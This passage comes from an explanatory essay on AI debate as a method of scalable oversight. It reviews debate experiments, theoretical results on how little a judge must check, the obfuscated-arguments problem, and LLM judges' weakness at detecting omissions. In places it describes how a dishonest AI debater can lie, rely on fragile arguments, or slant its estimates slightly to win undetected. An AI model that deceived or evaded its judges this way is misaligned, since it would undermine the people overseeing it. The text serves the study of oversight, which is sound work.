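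Part of that gain came from the rules, because the judge only had to choose between the two digits the debaters had named. In another version, the liar did not name a digit in advance and won if the judge made any mistake. The judge then chose among all ten digits, as it had with random pixels, and the honest side won 74.4% and 59.7% of the time, a smaller but still clear improvement. The experiment assigned one debater to be honest, so it does not test whether training would make debaters honest.

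### Checking a long argument by reading a little

Debate can reduce how much a judge has to check because the opponent narrows the dispute. If an agent claims a result after 1,000 steps of calculation, it can also state the result after 500, and the opponent says which half is wrong. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after ten rounds the judge has only one step to check.

A verifier can sometimes check a proof by reading very little of it. By the PCP theorem, people can encode solutions to a wide class of problems so that three randomly chosen bits give a meaningful test. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that the theorem does not apply when correctness depends on a judgment that nobody can write down as a formula. It proves that a small amount of checking can still be enough in such cases if two debaters compete.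 A person would need to judge only a fixed number of passages in a legal contract of any length, provided the debaters write out reasoning that careful human analysis could have checked in full.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much the judge has to read. One debater writes out all s steps of a calculation and the other points to a faulty one. The judge reads the location, the claimed result and its two inputs, which takes at most

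log₂(s) + 3

bits, or about 23 for a million steps. Letting the judge read at random would save very little. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the faulty step.

A real opponent may suspect that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the flaw, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addressed it for arguments that small errors do not overturn. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that random checks are enough for such arguments. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and a debater lists two-thirds of them as support. If the claim is false, at most half support it, so at least a sixth of all the papers are wrongly listed. That is at least a quarter of the list, so one random check finds a false entry with probability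 at least 1/4. If the debater instead lists 50 of 99 papers, one false entry could change the answer, and the opponent might have to check all 50. Under the paper's rules, a debater who relies on such a fragile argument loses.

In general, one check succeeds with probability at least 1/ρ, where ρ measures how easily a few errors can change the conclusion. If each piece of evidence needs its own argument, and this continues for d levels, the probability falls to 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. There is also a proof that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better. The claim that every step of the invoicing run is honest is among the worst cases. One dishonest step makes it false, so ρ is 1,000.

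Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether two debating models will have equal abilities and whether one will be truthful. They show that a judge can check a single model's work instead if errors in a small share ε of the answers behind the verdict would not change it. The number of human judgments then grows roughly as 1/ε. If any one wrong answer could change the verdict, the judge has to check every answer.

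### Experiments with weaker judges

The evidence for debate is strongest when the judge can't read the source. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged answers about stories they could not read. The debaters quoted passages from the stories, and debate improved the judges' accuracy. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, notes that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weaker judge without a debate.

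Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested judges that saw the whole problem and answer. Adding a critic raised the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, and had no significant effect in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit. Five pairs are too few to support a general rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

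### Faults with no single decisive passage

An omission leaves no passage in the output to point to. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI judges detect omissions and other errors in clinical notes based on consultation transcripts. They made faulty copies of correct notes by removing, adding or altering one fact, then gave the judges the transcript and a note. Guessing would identify the faulty note in 50% of pairs. Eight judge designs scored the faulty note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one had been removed.

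Having the judge list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note worked better. One version detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with a 2.7% false alarm rate, and another detected 36.9%, with a 6.2% rate. Both failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewing lists of acceptable answers caught 71% to 86% of planted wrong entries but only 10% to 38% of missing ones. The model that found the most missing entries also proposed over five unsupported additions per correct list.

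Random checks of the output are also poor at catching omissions, so a developer would have to sample the user's requirements instead. In a debate, if the rules allow it, the opponent could name a requirement that it claims the output misses, and the policy would have to show the passage that meets it. In the digit experiment, the debaters could not reveal blank pixels, so an honest debater could not prove that a digit wasn't an 8 by showing a gap where an 8 would have a line. This is probably why most successful lies involved an 8 or a 9.

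Other faults are spread over the whole output. Irving and colleagues warn that a debate follows one line of argument, while many judgments depend on combining several kinds of evidence. A report can also mislead by selecting which accurate facts to include. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can slant each of its estimates slightly and still win, and that the information this conveys about a question outside the debate can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their partial remedy is to compare estimates across many rounds, because a slant too small to dispute in any one round becomes detectable when it is repeated in the same direction.
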